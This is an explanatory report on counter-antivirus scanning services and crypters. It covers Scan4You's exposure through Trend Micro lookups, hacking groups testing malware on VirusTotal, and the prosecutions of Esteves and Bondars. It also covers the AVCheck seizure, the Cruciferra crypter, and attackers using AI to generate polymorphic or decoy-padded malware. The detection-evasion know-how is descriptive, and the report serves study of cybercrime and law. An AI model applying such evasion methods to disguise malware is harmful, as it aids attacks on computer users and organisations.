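Trend Micro could not have learned much from a single lookup of this kind, because it looks the same as one from an ordinary customer visiting an unfamiliar website. The company first had to work out where the lookups came from. According to The Tech Revolutionist's *A Five-Year Journey* (2018), a republished Trend Micro article, in 2012 the company's researchers were studying g01pack, a private kit that attacked visitors' browsers. They noticed that someone using internet addresses in Latvia was checking whether Trend Micro blocked the kit's web pages, just minutes before criminals began to use them. The lookups came from Scan4You, which was also checking many web pages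 unrelated to g01pack from the same addresses.

From then on, Trend Micro had reason to suspect any address that Scan4You looked up. Just before a campaign, customers usually checked the addresses of the landing pages to which they planned to send victims and of the command-and-control servers from which they would direct infected computers. In many cases the lookup allowed Trend Micro to block the domain before the criminal used it, so the verdict he had received was correct at the time but no longer held.

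Trend Micro could judge a new domain by who was asking about it, even if nothing on the website looked malicious yet. Most unfamiliar websites are harmless, but the suspicious requests arrived together from a source that few people had an innocent reason to use.

Bondars and Martisevs could have stopped the leak by dropping Trend Micro's verdicts on web addresses, but customers wanted them. The partners may also never have realised what the lookups revealed. But they knew the service was attracting attention. In 2013 Martisevs told Bondars that US authorities were investigating it, and Bondars answered that they needed to be discreet. Later Martisevs sent him an article that called Scan4You perhaps the best-known service of its kind. They discussed scaling back but carried on as before. By then Trend Micro had been in contact with the FBI since the spring of 2014, and it kept receiving the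 lookups until May 2017.

It is difficult to say how many attacks Trend Micro's blocking prevented. It protected people who used the company's products, but a criminal whose domain stopped working could register another. There is also some dispute about how Trend Micro got its information. Bondars' lawyers claimed that the company had improperly accessed Scan4You's administrative page and passed what it found to the FBI. An FBI agent conceded that he might have relied on information from Trend Micro. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit did not rule on whether the company had accessed the page.

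### What the lookups can and cannot measure

Trend Micro published monthly and daily numbers for Scan4You's web-address scans without stating the units. For each month from January to April 2017, the average of the daily numbers exactly matches the monthly number labelled for the following month. The monthly numbers therefore seem to be daily averages labelled one month late, so the table dates them one month earlier than Trend Micro did.

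| Month | Average number of recorded scans per day |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | 2,708 |
| April 2014 | 3,050 |
| December 2014 | 1,040 |
| December 2015 | 490 |
| May 2016 | 300 |
| December 2016 | 1,349 |
| April 2017 | 3,674 |

The recorded scans fell by almost 90% between September 2013 and May 2016, then rose above their earlier level. They reached 9,657 on May 5, 2017, four days before the series ends. The Daily Beast dates Martisevs' arrest to April, so the busiest days came after it. The reason for this last rise is unclear. Scan4You may have gained customers, or a few customers may have set up programs that checked the same addresses repeatedly.

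These numbers probably cover only part of the traffic. When Trend Micro compared Scan4You with two rivals, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, it left the vertical scale off the chart because it had only sampled data. The numbers also look too small to be complete. An average of 2,708 a day is about 81,000 a month, which is less than a single customer could run on the $30 plan, yet Scan4You was perhaps earning up to $15,000 a month at the time. Either Trend Micro recorded a small share of the address scans, or customers mostly scanned files, or both.

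A sample can still show whether activity rose or fell if it captures roughly the same share over time, but it cannot show how many customers there were or how many files they tested. The fall after 2013 does not necessarily mean that Scan4You lost most of its business, because customers could have stopped checking addresses but continued to scan files. Some may have given up address checks after noticing that their domains stopped working soon after a check. But the numbers do not support the idea that revenue doubled or tripled, since the monthly average exceeded its September 2013 level only in April 2014 and April 2017.

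The same caution applies to market share. VirusCheckMate and AVDetect leaked their lookups in the same way as Scan4You, so Trend Micro could compare all three, and Scan4You was always the largest. The comparison leaves out any service that sent Trend Micro no lookups, which the most careful criminals may have preferred. Scan4You's figures may also include activity from its resellers' customers, who would not have thought of themselves as Scan4You users.

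After Scan4You closed, Trend Micro expected Scan4You's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major rival still online. Lookups from VirusCheckMate did not grow significantly, so Trend Micro concluded that most of those customers had stopped using public CAV services. This is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that Scan4You was the market leader, because customers who moved to a private collection of antivirus products, or who used VirusCheckMate only for files, would not have added to the lookups.

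### Attackers who kept using VirusTotal

Some attackers tested their malware on VirusTotal, a public scanner, instead of a private one, even though they had more to lose than most of Scan4You's customers. The security researcher Brandon Dixon found several hacking teams using VirusTotal this way, by which time Google owned it. Two had links to state-sponsored operations, according to Engadget's *Hackers are using Google's antivirus tool to test their attacks* (2014). When a scanner flagged a file, the team changed and resubmitted it until it passed. Some teams also brought old malware back into use this way.

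Lau had suspected that many of the people he saw testing there in 2008 were hobbyists. Dixon watched for about five years and paid more attention to who was submitting the files. His method appears in Softpedia's *Using info from the service, threat actors can be identified, researcher finds* (2014). He used the paid version of VirusTotal, which gave him search functions and information about each submission. He then scored accounts for behaviour such as:

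- submitting several files within a short time;
- checking duplicates;
- giving files names that followed a pattern, or using an earlier pattern again.

Dixon could combine the score with other facts about an account, such as its country and total number of submissions, to list suspicious accounts for an analyst to review. None of these traits is proof by itself, because a security company also submits many files quickly, and a victim may send several versions of the malware they received. One group testing a spying program called NetTraveler behaved much like a victim, but Dixon used the filenames and the files themselves to identify its members as the program's authors.

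Another group began with one account in mid-August 2012 and later created more than 15. By November it had used them to submit over 100 samples, or roughly one a day. The extra accounts may have been an attempt to make the samples look unrelated, but Dixon was still able to connect the accounts. The group also took steps to keep server details out of the files before it launched the operation, so it seems to have understood that other people might read its submissions.

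VirusTotal gave an observer much more information than Scan4You's lookups gave Trend Micro. Dixon could examine successive versions of a program and follow a group for months while it was still developing its malware. Trend Micro saw web addresses, often only minutes before an attack, but it could block the domains immediately. Other paying VirusTotal users could also see Dixon's information, while Scan4You's lookups went to Trend Micro's own servers.

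Dixon could only find groups whose habits gave them away, so his work does not show how common such testing was. Engadget thought the publicity could help Google and antivirus companies catch people who misused the site, but might also lead the less careful groups to hide their activity.

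## The prosecutions and the law on testing services, 2015 to 2020

Running a file through many antivirus engines is not a crime in itself, and VirusTotal does it openly. Between 2015 and 2020, prosecutors in Britain and the United States won convictions against three men who ran private scanners. In each case they relied on evidence of what the man knew about his customers and what he meant to help them do.

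### Goncalo Esteves and the British law on hacking tools

Goncalo Esteves, from Colchester in eastern England, ran reFUD.me, one of the sites that resold Scan4You's scans. Under the name KillaMuvz he also sold two crypters, Cryptex Lite and Cryptex Reborn. Police raided his house in November 2015 after a joint investigation by Trend Micro and Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA).

According to the National Crime Agency's *Cyber criminal made thousands of pounds with product-testing site for hackers*, a month of Cryptex Lite cost $7.99 and a lifetime licence for Cryptex Reborn cost $90. The agency traced £32,000 to more than 800 PayPal payments, or about £40 each. Esteves also accepted Bitcoin and Amazon vouchers, so he probably earned much more. The Register's *Essex black hat behind Cryptex and reFUD gets two years behind bars* (2018) reports that prosecutors valued his Bitcoin at £500,000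 at its height but £15,700 when he pleaded guilty. The prosecutor described numerous untraceable transfers out of the wallet, which probably explain most of the drop. The Register attributes the drop to a crash in Bitcoin's price, but the price had fallen by far less than 97%.

The scanner may have served mainly to attract buyers for the crypters. The NCA says customers paid for scans, but it also quotes an advertisement in which Esteves called the service free. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that reFUD.me opened in February 2015 and claimed 1.2 million scans by the time it closed several months later. At Scan4You's lowest price, that many scans would have cost Esteves $360, the price of four Cryptex Reborn licences.

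Esteves pleaded guilty in January 2018 to two offences under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and one of money laundering. A judge at Blackfriars Crown Court in London sentenced him to two years in prison on February 15. Trend Micro wrongly dates the sentence to January, the month of his plea.

Section 3A deals with people who provide tools for computer crime. The statute, published under the heading *Computer misuse offences*, calls such a tool an "article", a term that includes any program or data in electronic form. A person commits an offence by doing any of the following:

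- making, adapting, supplying or offering an article with the intention that someone will use it to commit or assist a hacking offence;
- supplying or offering an article in the belief that someone is likely to use it that way;
- obtaining an article in order to use it that way or to pass it on for such use.

Enterprise Times' *KillaMuvz jailed for 24 months* (2018) describes the charges against Esteves in terms of intent, and prosecutors had good evidence of it. Adrian Flasher of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) said Esteves discussed with his customers how to use the software for criminal purposes. One customer on Skype wanted a remote-access trojan, a program that secretly controls someone else's computer, to spy on his ex-girlfriend. Esteves first suggested doing something nice for her instead, but sold him the trojan when he persisted. Esteves had claimed his business was legitimate,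 but the prosecutor compared his sales to offering to disconnect burglar alarms so that burglars could get in.

A crypter is clearly an article under section 3A. A scanner is less obviously one, because its operator supplies only verdicts on a file the customer already has. The verdicts are data in electronic form, so they probably qualify, but no court had to decide the point because Esteves pleaded guilty.

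### How British prosecutors treat tools with lawful uses

Parliament added section 3A in 2006. Security researchers worried that it was too broad, because many of their tools are also useful to criminals. The government responded to their lobbying by issuing guidelines (Virus Bulletin, *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban*, 2008).

A later version of this guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, requires prosecutors to consider whether a tool was developed solely for computer crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. They should also consider how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. A researcher who sends a tool to a vetted list of security professionals is in a better position than one who posts it openly. Possessing a tool is not an offence by itself, and a supplier who only suspects that someone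 will misuse it lacks the belief that the law requires.

These tests are harder for new tools to meet than for established ones. When the original guidance appeared, a reader of the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper commented under *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* that the developer of an innovative program cannot point to wide use or a large user base. Another reader was somewhat reassured that the guidance recognised a legitimate industry making tools to test computer security. CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argued that only a change in the law could give researchers the comfort they need.

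The Act also does not define "likely", which matters for a scanner with both criminal and legitimate customers. Suppose 1% of a private scanner's 1,000 customers are criminals. Any one customer is unlikely to use the verdicts for a crime, but the operator can be almost certain that he is helping about ten people who will. Section 3A seems to concern the particular article supplied, which would favour the operator. His position would be much worse if one of the ten told him what the scan was for, as Esteves' customer did.

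Esteves received two years, the maximum for a single section 3A offence. According to the CPS guidance, prosecutors can sometimes choose a charge with a higher penalty. Supplying articles for use in fraud, for example, carries up to ten years.

### From the arrests in Latvia to a 14-year sentence

The operators of Scan4You faced much longer sentences in the United States. Authorities arrested Bondars and Martisevs in Latvia in May 2017, according to SecurityWeek's *U.S. Jury Convicts Operator of Counter AV Service Scan4You*. Bondars lived there, and Martisevs was on a trip. Latvia then extradited both men to the United States.

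Martisevs pleaded guilty in March 2018 to conspiracy and to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. Bondars went to trial, and after five days the jury convicted him on May 16, 2018, on three counts:

- conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, with a maximum of 5 years;
- conspiracy to commit wire fraud, with a maximum of 20 years;
- aiding and abetting computer intrusions, with a maximum of 10 years.

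In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*, an official said prosecutors considered people like Bondars "just as culpable" as the hackers they helped.

The jury did acquit Bondars of aiding and abetting wire fraud, the use of electronic communications to cheat people out of money or property. It found him guilty of conspiracy for joining an agreement that included fraud, but decided that prosecutors had not proved he helped anyone carry out a fraud. Jurors don't have to explain their verdicts, but they may have thought that a scan contributed more directly to breaking into a computer than to the fraud that followed.

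In September 2018, Judge Liam O'Grady sentenced Bondars to 14 years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. SecurityWeek described the prison term as one of the longest a US court had imposed for cybercrime.

### How a loss of $20.5 billion entered the sentence

The US Department of Justice announced that the court had also found a loss of $20.5 billion. This figure covers harm to victims, including victims of Scan4You's customers, and the service's owners earned only a tiny fraction of it. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, a defendant can be responsible for harm from crimes he aided and from foreseeable crimes his partners committed as part of a joint plan.

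Federal judges use the Guidelines to calculate a recommended range before they choose a sentence. Each offence has a starting level, and the judge adds or subtracts levels for particular facts. In 2018 a wire fraud conspiracy started at level 7, and a loss of more than $550 million added 30 levels, the most any loss could add. That made level 37 before any other adjustments. For someone with no criminal record, level 37 meant 210 to 262 months in prison. The range is advisory, and Bondars' sentence of 168 months was well below the range for level 37.

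Most of the $20.5 billion probably comes from a rule in the Guidelines, not from an estimate of actual losses. The rule counts each stolen payment card as a loss of at least $500, regardless of how much the thieves charged to it. The retail breach involved about 40 million cards, or $20 billion under this rule, and the $500 million in fraud losses from Citadel brings the total to $20.5 billion. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't show the calculation, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

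If this is how the court reached its figure, the $500 rule may not have affected the recommended range. Even without that rule, the retailer's expenses of $292 million and Citadel's losses of more than $500 million come to about $792 million. To get below the highest bracket, Bondars would have needed the judge to exclude about $242 million of this, perhaps by arguing that the thieves would have succeeded without his scanner.

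British courts are more cautious about losses that did not occur. In a case described in the CPS guidance, Charles Brown gained access to 83 bank accounts but caused no actual loss. The prosecution and defence agreed that the potential loss was just over £200,000. The Court of Appeal reduced his sentence from three years to two, holding that potential loss makes an offence worse but should not determine how a court values the offence.

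A court sentenced Martisevs to 78 months in prison on April 19, 2019. TASS's *US court sentences Russian to 6.5 years in jail on cybercrime charges* (2019), which spells his name Yuri Martyshev, reports that he also had to pay about $8.8 million in restitution. The restitution was about 70 times the $125,000 in profits he had agreed to hand over, but a very small part of the loss in Bondars' case. Restitution covers victims' actual losses, so the $500 minimum does not apply to it. Martisevs' lawyer said he would not appeal because of the plea agreement. Bondars' prison sentence was more than twice as long, but Martisevs had pleaded guilty, testified at the trial and avoided a conviction for conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

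### What Bondars argued on appeal

On January 10, 2020, the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld Bondars' conviction in case No. 18-4718. The three judges agreed, but their opinion was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts in the circuit.

Bondars argued that he had merely sold a service. In US law, a seller does not join a conspiracy just because a buyer goes on to commit a crime. Bondars had asked the trial judge to tell the jury that a buyer-seller relationship alone was not enough to prove a conspiracy, and the judge had refused.

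The appeals court found that this refusal had not seriously harmed Bondars's defence. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict him only if he knew the purpose of the agreement and deliberately joined it. Prosecutors had also presented extensive evidence of an agreement between Bondars and Martisevs, his business partner rather than a customer. The two sides disputed whether the instruction could apply to such a case, but the appeals court did not decide the question.

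Bondars also objected to the verdict form, which asked whether he knew that "a" computer intrusion was occurring or about to occur. He had wanted it to say "the" intrusion, arguing that the jury could otherwise convict him over any possible offence by any unknown user. The court answered that the form also required an intention to further "that" intrusion, so jurors had to find that he knew of a relevant crime and meant to help with it, although he did not need to know the identity of everyone involved.

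Bondars cited *Superior Growers*, a 1992 case in which prosecutors accused the owner of a garden supply store of conspiring to help customers grow marijuana. Another appeals court found that indictment defective because it described legal sales without alleging that the owner knew of a crime and intended to further it. The Fourth Circuit replied that the jury instructions in Bondars' trial had covered both knowledge and intent. It added that any error would have been harmless because the jury had convicted Bondars of conspiring to commit the crimes as well as conspiring to help others commit them.

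Bondars also said that he had built Scan4You for legitimate purposes, had never communicated directly with customers, and did not know what any of them planned. The court compared him to the defendant in *Zambrano*, a 1985 case, who sold blank plastic cards to middlemen who turned them into counterfeit credit cards. The *Zambrano* court reasoned that nobody would have bought the blanks except for unlawful use, so the seller must have intended that use when he kept supplying them.

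The comparison is imperfect, because some people have lawful reasons to scan a file privately. The Fourth Circuit's conclusion is stronger than the comparison alone, because the court also relied on evidence about how Bondars and Martisevs ran their service. It cited their advertising to hackers, their use of the scanner for their own malware, their agreements with prolific hackers and their aliases. Martisevs also testified that they knew they were breaking the law.

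Their private messages supported his testimony. Martisevs sent Bondars an article about the arrest of a Scan4You partner in Britain, almost certainly Esteves, but they kept the service running. Prosecutors also used messages from before 2009, when the charged conspiracy began. Bondars objected that these only made him look like a criminal in general. The trial judge admitted them as evidence of motive, intent and knowledge, and told the jury to use them only for limited purposes.

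The opinion cites no message in which Bondars discussed a particular customer's attack. The court inferred his intent from the kind of business he ran, so the decision is more worrying for operators of similar services than the wording of the verdict form might suggest.

His lawyers had also tried to show that people have a legitimate need for anonymous scanning, partly by questioning an FBI agent about Trend Micro's alleged access to Scan4You's administrative page. The trial judge allowed lengthy questioning but did not let them imply that the agent had acted illegally. The appeals court held that this gave Bondars enough room to present his defence. It ruled that the jury had ample evidence that Bondars had a criminal purpose, but did not rule that anonymous scanning lacks legitimate uses.

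### When private scanning is lawful

Penetration testers break into a client's computers, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. According to Virus Bulletin, specialist consulting firms have long built their own malware for this work, and larger firms later began to offer it too. Before using their malware, testers may want to know whether antivirus products will detect it. If they send it to VirusTotal, vendors may add a signature for it and spoil the test.

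A penetration tester who checks whether antivirus software detects his tools is doing the same thing as a Scan4You customer, but his client has authorised the break-in. The British offence of unauthorised access and the US charge against Bondars both depend on a lack of permission, so a scan that helps only with an authorised test does not assist a hacking offence. A tester who goes beyond what the client agreed to would lose this protection.

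Software makers, by contrast, may scan privately to check an unreleased product for false alarms without giving copies to outsiders. The table compares Scan4You with two invented examples of lawful scanning.

| | Scan4You | A penetration tester's own scanner | A private scanner sold to software companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Anyone who signs up | The firm's staff | Companies that the operator has checked |
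| How the operator finds customers | Hacking forums | Does not seek any | Trade events and business contacts |
| What the operator knows | Criminals use it, and he uses it for his own malware | A client has approved the attack | Customers want to avoid false alarms |
| Whether vendors receive the files | No | No | No |

The last row is the same for all three, including the tester and the software company, so a promise not to share files cannot be what makes a scanner criminal. The Justice Department nevertheless gave this promise as its example of how Scan4You differed from legitimate services, which it described as sharing files with the antivirus industry and telling their users so. That is a fair description of VirusTotal.

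The promise of secrecy can still help show what an operator intended, because it matters more to some customers than to others. A software company that discovers a false alarm usually needs the vendor to examine the file and correct the mistake, while a malware author needs the vendor never to see it. An operator who advertises secrecy on a hacker forum probably knows that he is attracting malware authors.

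Bondars would still have been guilty of helping Scan4You's criminal customers even if others had used the service lawfully, such as a penetration tester on an authorised job. The operator of a scanner for software companies does not become a criminal because one customer deceives him, but his legal risk grows if he learns what that customer is doing and continues to provide scans.

US prosecutors later received guidance on good-faith security research, quoted in the CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors*. It covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. A penetration tester or researcher may meet these conditions, but someone who runs a scanner for strangers would have trouble meeting them because he doesn't control what his customers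 do with the scan results.

### Whether the arrests deterred anyone

Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* presents the case as a warning to others who help cybercriminals. It reports that lookups from VirusCheckMate, the main surviving rival, did not grow significantly after Scan4You closed in May 2017. This suggests that few customers who checked web addresses moved there. The lookups did not cover file scans or private collections of antivirus products, so customers may have continued testing malware in those ways.

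The timing makes it even harder to draw conclusions about the effect of punishment. Scan4You's customers had to decide where to go in May 2017, a year before the jury convicted Bondars and 16 months before his sentencing, so his 14-year prison term cannot explain their choices. They may have feared that the FBI had obtained Scan4You's records, or they may not have trusted the remaining rival.

Earlier arrests do not seem to have scared customers away for long. British police arrested Esteves in November 2015, and Trend Micro reports that the owner of RazorScanner, another reseller, was arrested in April 2016. The lookups that Trend Micro recorded from Scan4You rose about twelvefold between May 2016 and April 2017. A few heavy users could account for much of this increase, but a general retreat from such services seems unlikely.

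Operators also faced a greater risk of prosecution than their customers. When Enterprise Times asked the NCA how many of Esteves' customers it had traced and arrested, the agency declined to comment. The long American sentences may have discouraged some people from opening a scanner, but that effect can't be measured. They did not discourage everyone, since AVCheck offered criminals the same kind of testing until the authorities seized it in 2025.

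## AVCheck and the crypter market, 2017 to 2026

AVCheck was probably already open when Scan4You closed in 2017. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used AVCheck and three related websites for more than a decade by the time authorities seized them in May 2025. The oldest of the four must therefore date from 2015 or earlier, though AVCheck may have opened somewhat later.

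This weakens Trend Micro's conclusion, drawn from VirusCheckMate's lookups, that most of Scan4You's customers gave up public CAV services, because the comparison did not include AVCheck. AVCheck may have been too small to matter in 2017, or its operator may have blocked the web-address lookups that exposed Scan4You. If the operator did block them, customers could have moved to AVCheck without Trend Micro noticing.

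AVCheck's name resembles Av-check, one of the services Krebs described in 2009, but this doesn't prove they were the same business. The man Dutch police suspect of running AVCheck was only 16 or 17 at the time.

### A scanner with its own crypting shops

Authorities seized the domains of AVCheck, Cryptor.biz, Cryptor.live and Crypt.guru. In *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, the Netherlands Police call AVCheck one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world and describe Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru as related services. The U.S. Department of Justice treats all four sites as parts of one crypting syndicate.

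Selling scanning and crypting together makes business sense. A customer whose file fails a scan is likely to buy a crypter, and a crypting service with its own scanner can check its stubs as often as it likes without paying anyone. Esteves had combined the two on a smaller scale with reFUD.me and Cryptex. It is unclear how far the AVCheck group shared staff or money.

According to the Justice Department, investigators made undercover purchases from the sites, analysed the purchases, and concluded that the services were designed for cybercrime. An undercover buyer can see the same features, instructions and customer support as a paying criminal. Purchases can provide some of the evidence that, in Bondars' case, came from private messages and a partner's testimony, but they do not show what an operator knew about his other customers.

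The most specific published link to real attacks involves Cryptor.biz. In court filings quoted by The Record, the FBI said the criminals behind the Ryuk ransomware used the site to develop and deploy it. One person directly involved in developing Ryuk had accounts at several CAV and crypting services. The FBI also linked Cryptor.biz to at least 37 other investigations in 29 of its field offices, more than half of the total.

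An investigation could be "associated" with Cryptor.biz because a suspect had paid for crypting or because agents had found a file that came from the site. The 37 investigations therefore don't show how many attacks would have failed without it. They are still good evidence of wide use, since it's unlikely that so many offices were all pursuing the same few customers.

### The seizure within Operation Endgame

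US prosecutors applied for seizure warrants on May 15, 2025. On May 27, US authorities, together with Dutch and Finnish police, seized the four domains and the server behind them. Some later reports give the wrong year for the takedown, including Cybersecurity Help's *Administrator of AVCheck malware testing service arrested in the Netherlands*, which dates it to May 2024.

The mistake may come from confusion with the first actions of Operation Endgame, the international police campaign that included the AVCheck seizure. Endgame targets services that help criminals get malware onto victims' computers. Hackread's *Operation Endgame* lists Smokeloader and Bumblebee, two programs that secretly install other malware, among the campaign's 2024 targets. In May 2025 the campaign also disrupted DanaBot, a malware network that had infected 300,000 computers and caused an estimated $50 million in damage.

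Dutch police connected AVCheck to Endgame because suspects in that operation commonly used services like it. Matthijs Jaspers, who leads the Dutch High Tech Crime Team, argued that closing AVCheck disrupts criminals at the earliest stage of their work and so prevents victims. Seizing the server of an active malware network can help only after computers are infected. A criminal who loses his scanner may have to delay an attack or launch it without knowing which antivirus products will detect it. The benefit depends on how quickly he finds another scanner.

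### Warning customers and collecting their data

The operator of a seized website can open another and direct his old customers to it. To make AVCheck's customers more reluctant to follow, Dutch police created a fake login page to warn users and deter them from continuing. Customers had trusted AVCheck with unreleased malware, and now they knew that police could control a page that looked like part of the service. The page's stated purpose was to warn them, but they could not be sure it hadn't also recorded what they typed.

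SecurityWeek's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement* reports that the authorities seized the service's database, which held email addresses and other data connecting its use to known ransomware groups. This was better evidence about customers than a warning page could collect. A CAV service that keeps its promise not to send files to antivirus companies can still hold records that are dangerous to its customers, because if it sells subscriptions, it has to track which accounts have paid.

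Investigators seem to have had some of this information well before the seizure. Prosecutors applied for the warrants 12 days before the authorities took the server, and the supporting affidavit already described email addresses linked to ransomware groups. The Dutch police also say their investigation had produced key evidence about administrators and users over several years. Email addresses can help police recognise one person behind several accounts, as with the Ryuk developer, but unlike the web addresses Trend Micro received from Scan4You, they would not help a security product block anything.

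Police also worked with the antivirus companies in Project Melissa, a Dutch partnership between public authorities and security businesses against ransomware. They said they did so because CAV services abuse legal antivirus software. A scanner like AVCheck needs a working, up-to-date copy of every product it offers, so its operator must keep getting software from the companies he is working against. Those companies might recognise his licences or the way his machines request updates. The police have not explained what the companies contributed in this case.

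### The arrest at Schiphol

On January 11, 2026, more than seven months after the seizure, the Dutch military police arrested a 33-year-old Dutchman at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on suspicion of running AVCheck. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) says that the Dutch Public Prosecution Service announced the arrest later that week and that his name had not been released.

According to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*, the suspect had removed himself from the Dutch population register and left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the takedown. Police arrested him on his return and seized his data storage devices. Prosecutors also suspect two Amsterdam companies of helping criminals test malware. A registered company leaves more records than the aliases Bondars and Martisevs used, though these companies may also have had other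 business.

It isn't clear when police first identified him. The Register's *Dutch cops cuff alleged AVCheck malware kingpin in Amsterdam* credits intelligence from the takedown, and Hackread mentions data on the seized servers. But the Dutch police said in May 2025 that they already had key evidence about the administrators. They may have already known about him and used the servers to strengthen the case, or the earlier evidence may have concerned other people.

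He was in custody in mid-January while investigators examined his devices, and no court had yet decided whether he was guilty. Evidence of what he knew and intended would presumably matter in the Netherlands, as it did in Britain and the United States, particularly if the defence argued that the companies sold an ordinary scanning service.

### Cruciferra and its customers

A few months after the AVCheck seizure, a seller began advertising a crypter called Cruciferra on a criminal forum. The first detailed account of it, *Unpacking “Cruciferra”*, was published by the email security company Proofpoint on July 20, 2026, and dates the first sales to the fall of 2025. Customers pay $450 to $2,000 a month, depending on the features. The name seems to cover several crypters that the seller offers together.

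Proofpoint observed several apparently unconnected criminal groups using Cruciferra in dozens of email campaigns. Most of the campaigns delivered widely available malware, such as programs that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of a computer. The customers seem to have bought the disguise for their malware separately from the malware itself, as buyers did in 2007.

One customer was TA4922, Proofpoint's name for a Chinese-speaking criminal group. Between late April and early June 2026, it ran four campaigns of up to 250 messages each, posing as India's Income Tax Department. The group used Cruciferra to disguise and deliver AsyncRAT, a free, open-source remote-access program. If TA4922 paid the advertised price, it spent at least $450 a month on Cruciferra. Other customers impersonated the US Social Security Administration or sent hotels a false complaint about bed bugs.

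Financial services accounted for 34% of the targets that Proofpoint counted, healthcare for 25%, government for 10% and education for 7%. Proofpoint thinks the criminals mostly chose targets opportunistically, not by industry. The percentages may also reflect which organisations buy Proofpoint's products, since the company can most easily see email sent to its own customers. For the same reason, it may have missed Cruciferra files that reached victims in other ways.

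The seller appears to produce files on a large scale. Proofpoint searched VirusTotal for files made with Cruciferra and examined the times recorded inside them. According to those times, a new file was made every few minutes between 2:53 and 3:34 a.m. on July 9, 2026, which is probably too fast for someone preparing them by hand. The recorded times could be false, but Proofpoint had no reason to think so.

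Cruciferra varies its encryption to make signatures harder to write, but Proofpoint could recognise many of its files because their descriptive labels followed a common format. Shared stubs had similarly exposed earlier crypters. The seller can change the labels, but only after learning that they identify the files.

Proofpoint also found apparent test versions with experimental features, so the seller was still developing the product. The test versions don't show which antivirus products he tested it against, or whether he used a CAV service, his own machines or customer reports.

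### What AI has changed in making variants

Testing a disguised file was already cheap by Scan4You's time. Producing a working variant took more skill or more money, and AI reduces the need for both because it can rewrite code or add harmless-looking material to a program much faster than a person can.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described real operations in which criminals and state-backed groups used malware that could change its behaviour with AI while running. In February 2026, Google reported that AI was also making attackers more productive at developing malware. This is less dramatic but may matter more, because malware written with AI doesn't have to contact a model from the victim's computer.

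The edition of May 2026, again titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), says that AI has sped up the development of polymorphic malware. It names four malware families that used AI for disguise:

- PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE contacted Google's Gemini model for new code, which could make old signatures less useful;
- CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM contained decoy code, material with no function except to make the program look harmless.

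Groups with suspected links to Russia used the two families with decoy code against Ukrainian organisations. LONGSTREAM contained 32 unnecessary checks of the computer's daylight saving status. In CANFAIL, Google's researchers found comments, apparently written by the model, that explained which blocks of code were unused.

Virus writers were already padding their decryption routines with useless instructions in the 1990s. AI can produce filler that reads like a plausible administrative program, with little work from the attacker. But filler does not hide what the malware does once it runs, and Google calls much of this use of AI experimental.

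Malware that contacts a hosted model also takes a risk because the model's owner receives the requests, as the owner of a hosted detector does. Google says it disables accounts that misuse Gemini. An attacker can avoid this risk by running an open model on his own computer. Developers have also trained models to produce files that a given scanner does not flag, which automates the cycle of changing and retesting files.

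The best recent evidence on AI-assisted attacks in general comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on November 24, 2026, describes attacks with AI agents, which can carry out many steps of an intrusion on their own. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people without such tools, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness. The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier.

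This finding concerns breaking into networks and can't simply be applied to crypters. An agent inside a company's network may try thousands of things that defenders can see, but they can't see the variants someone produces on his own computer until he submits or distributes a file. Cheap open models help in both cases, however, and Google's reports show a similar pattern of mostly familiar methods becoming easier to use.

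The November finding describes what attackers had done, and they may not yet have been using the strongest models. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organisation. If such models become as good at disguising malware as they are at writing ordinary software, a customer might get a private stub for every campaign instead of sharing one with strangers. That would remove the main weakness of shared crypters. But in July 2026 criminals were still using Cruciferra, which was priced at hundreds of dollars a month.

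### Whether takedowns reduce the trade

Police have closed two of the largest CAV services, but criminals can still buy disguised malware. The trade might have grown more without the closures, so its survival doesn't prove that they failed. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many files criminals tested before and after each closure, including on services that sent no data to security companies. Nobody has published such a count for AVCheck.

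Cruciferra is only indirect evidence of the seizure's effect. This crypter went on sale within months of the seizure, so the action against AVCheck and its crypting sites did not deter everyone. But a crypter does not replace AVCheck as a scanner, and Cruciferra might have appeared at the same time without the police action.

Prices could reveal whether the closures made the trade more difficult. If sellers face a greater risk of arrest, they may charge more, and customers with fewer alternatives may have to pay. The available prices do rise over time:

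| Product or service | Period | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise for one malicious file | 2007 | $1 to $5 | eWeek |
| Cryptex Lite | 2015 | $7.99 a month | National Crime Agency |
| Crypting services in general | May 2025 | $15 to $1,000, depending on use | The Record |
| Cruciferra | July 2026 | $450 to $2,000 a month | Proofpoint |

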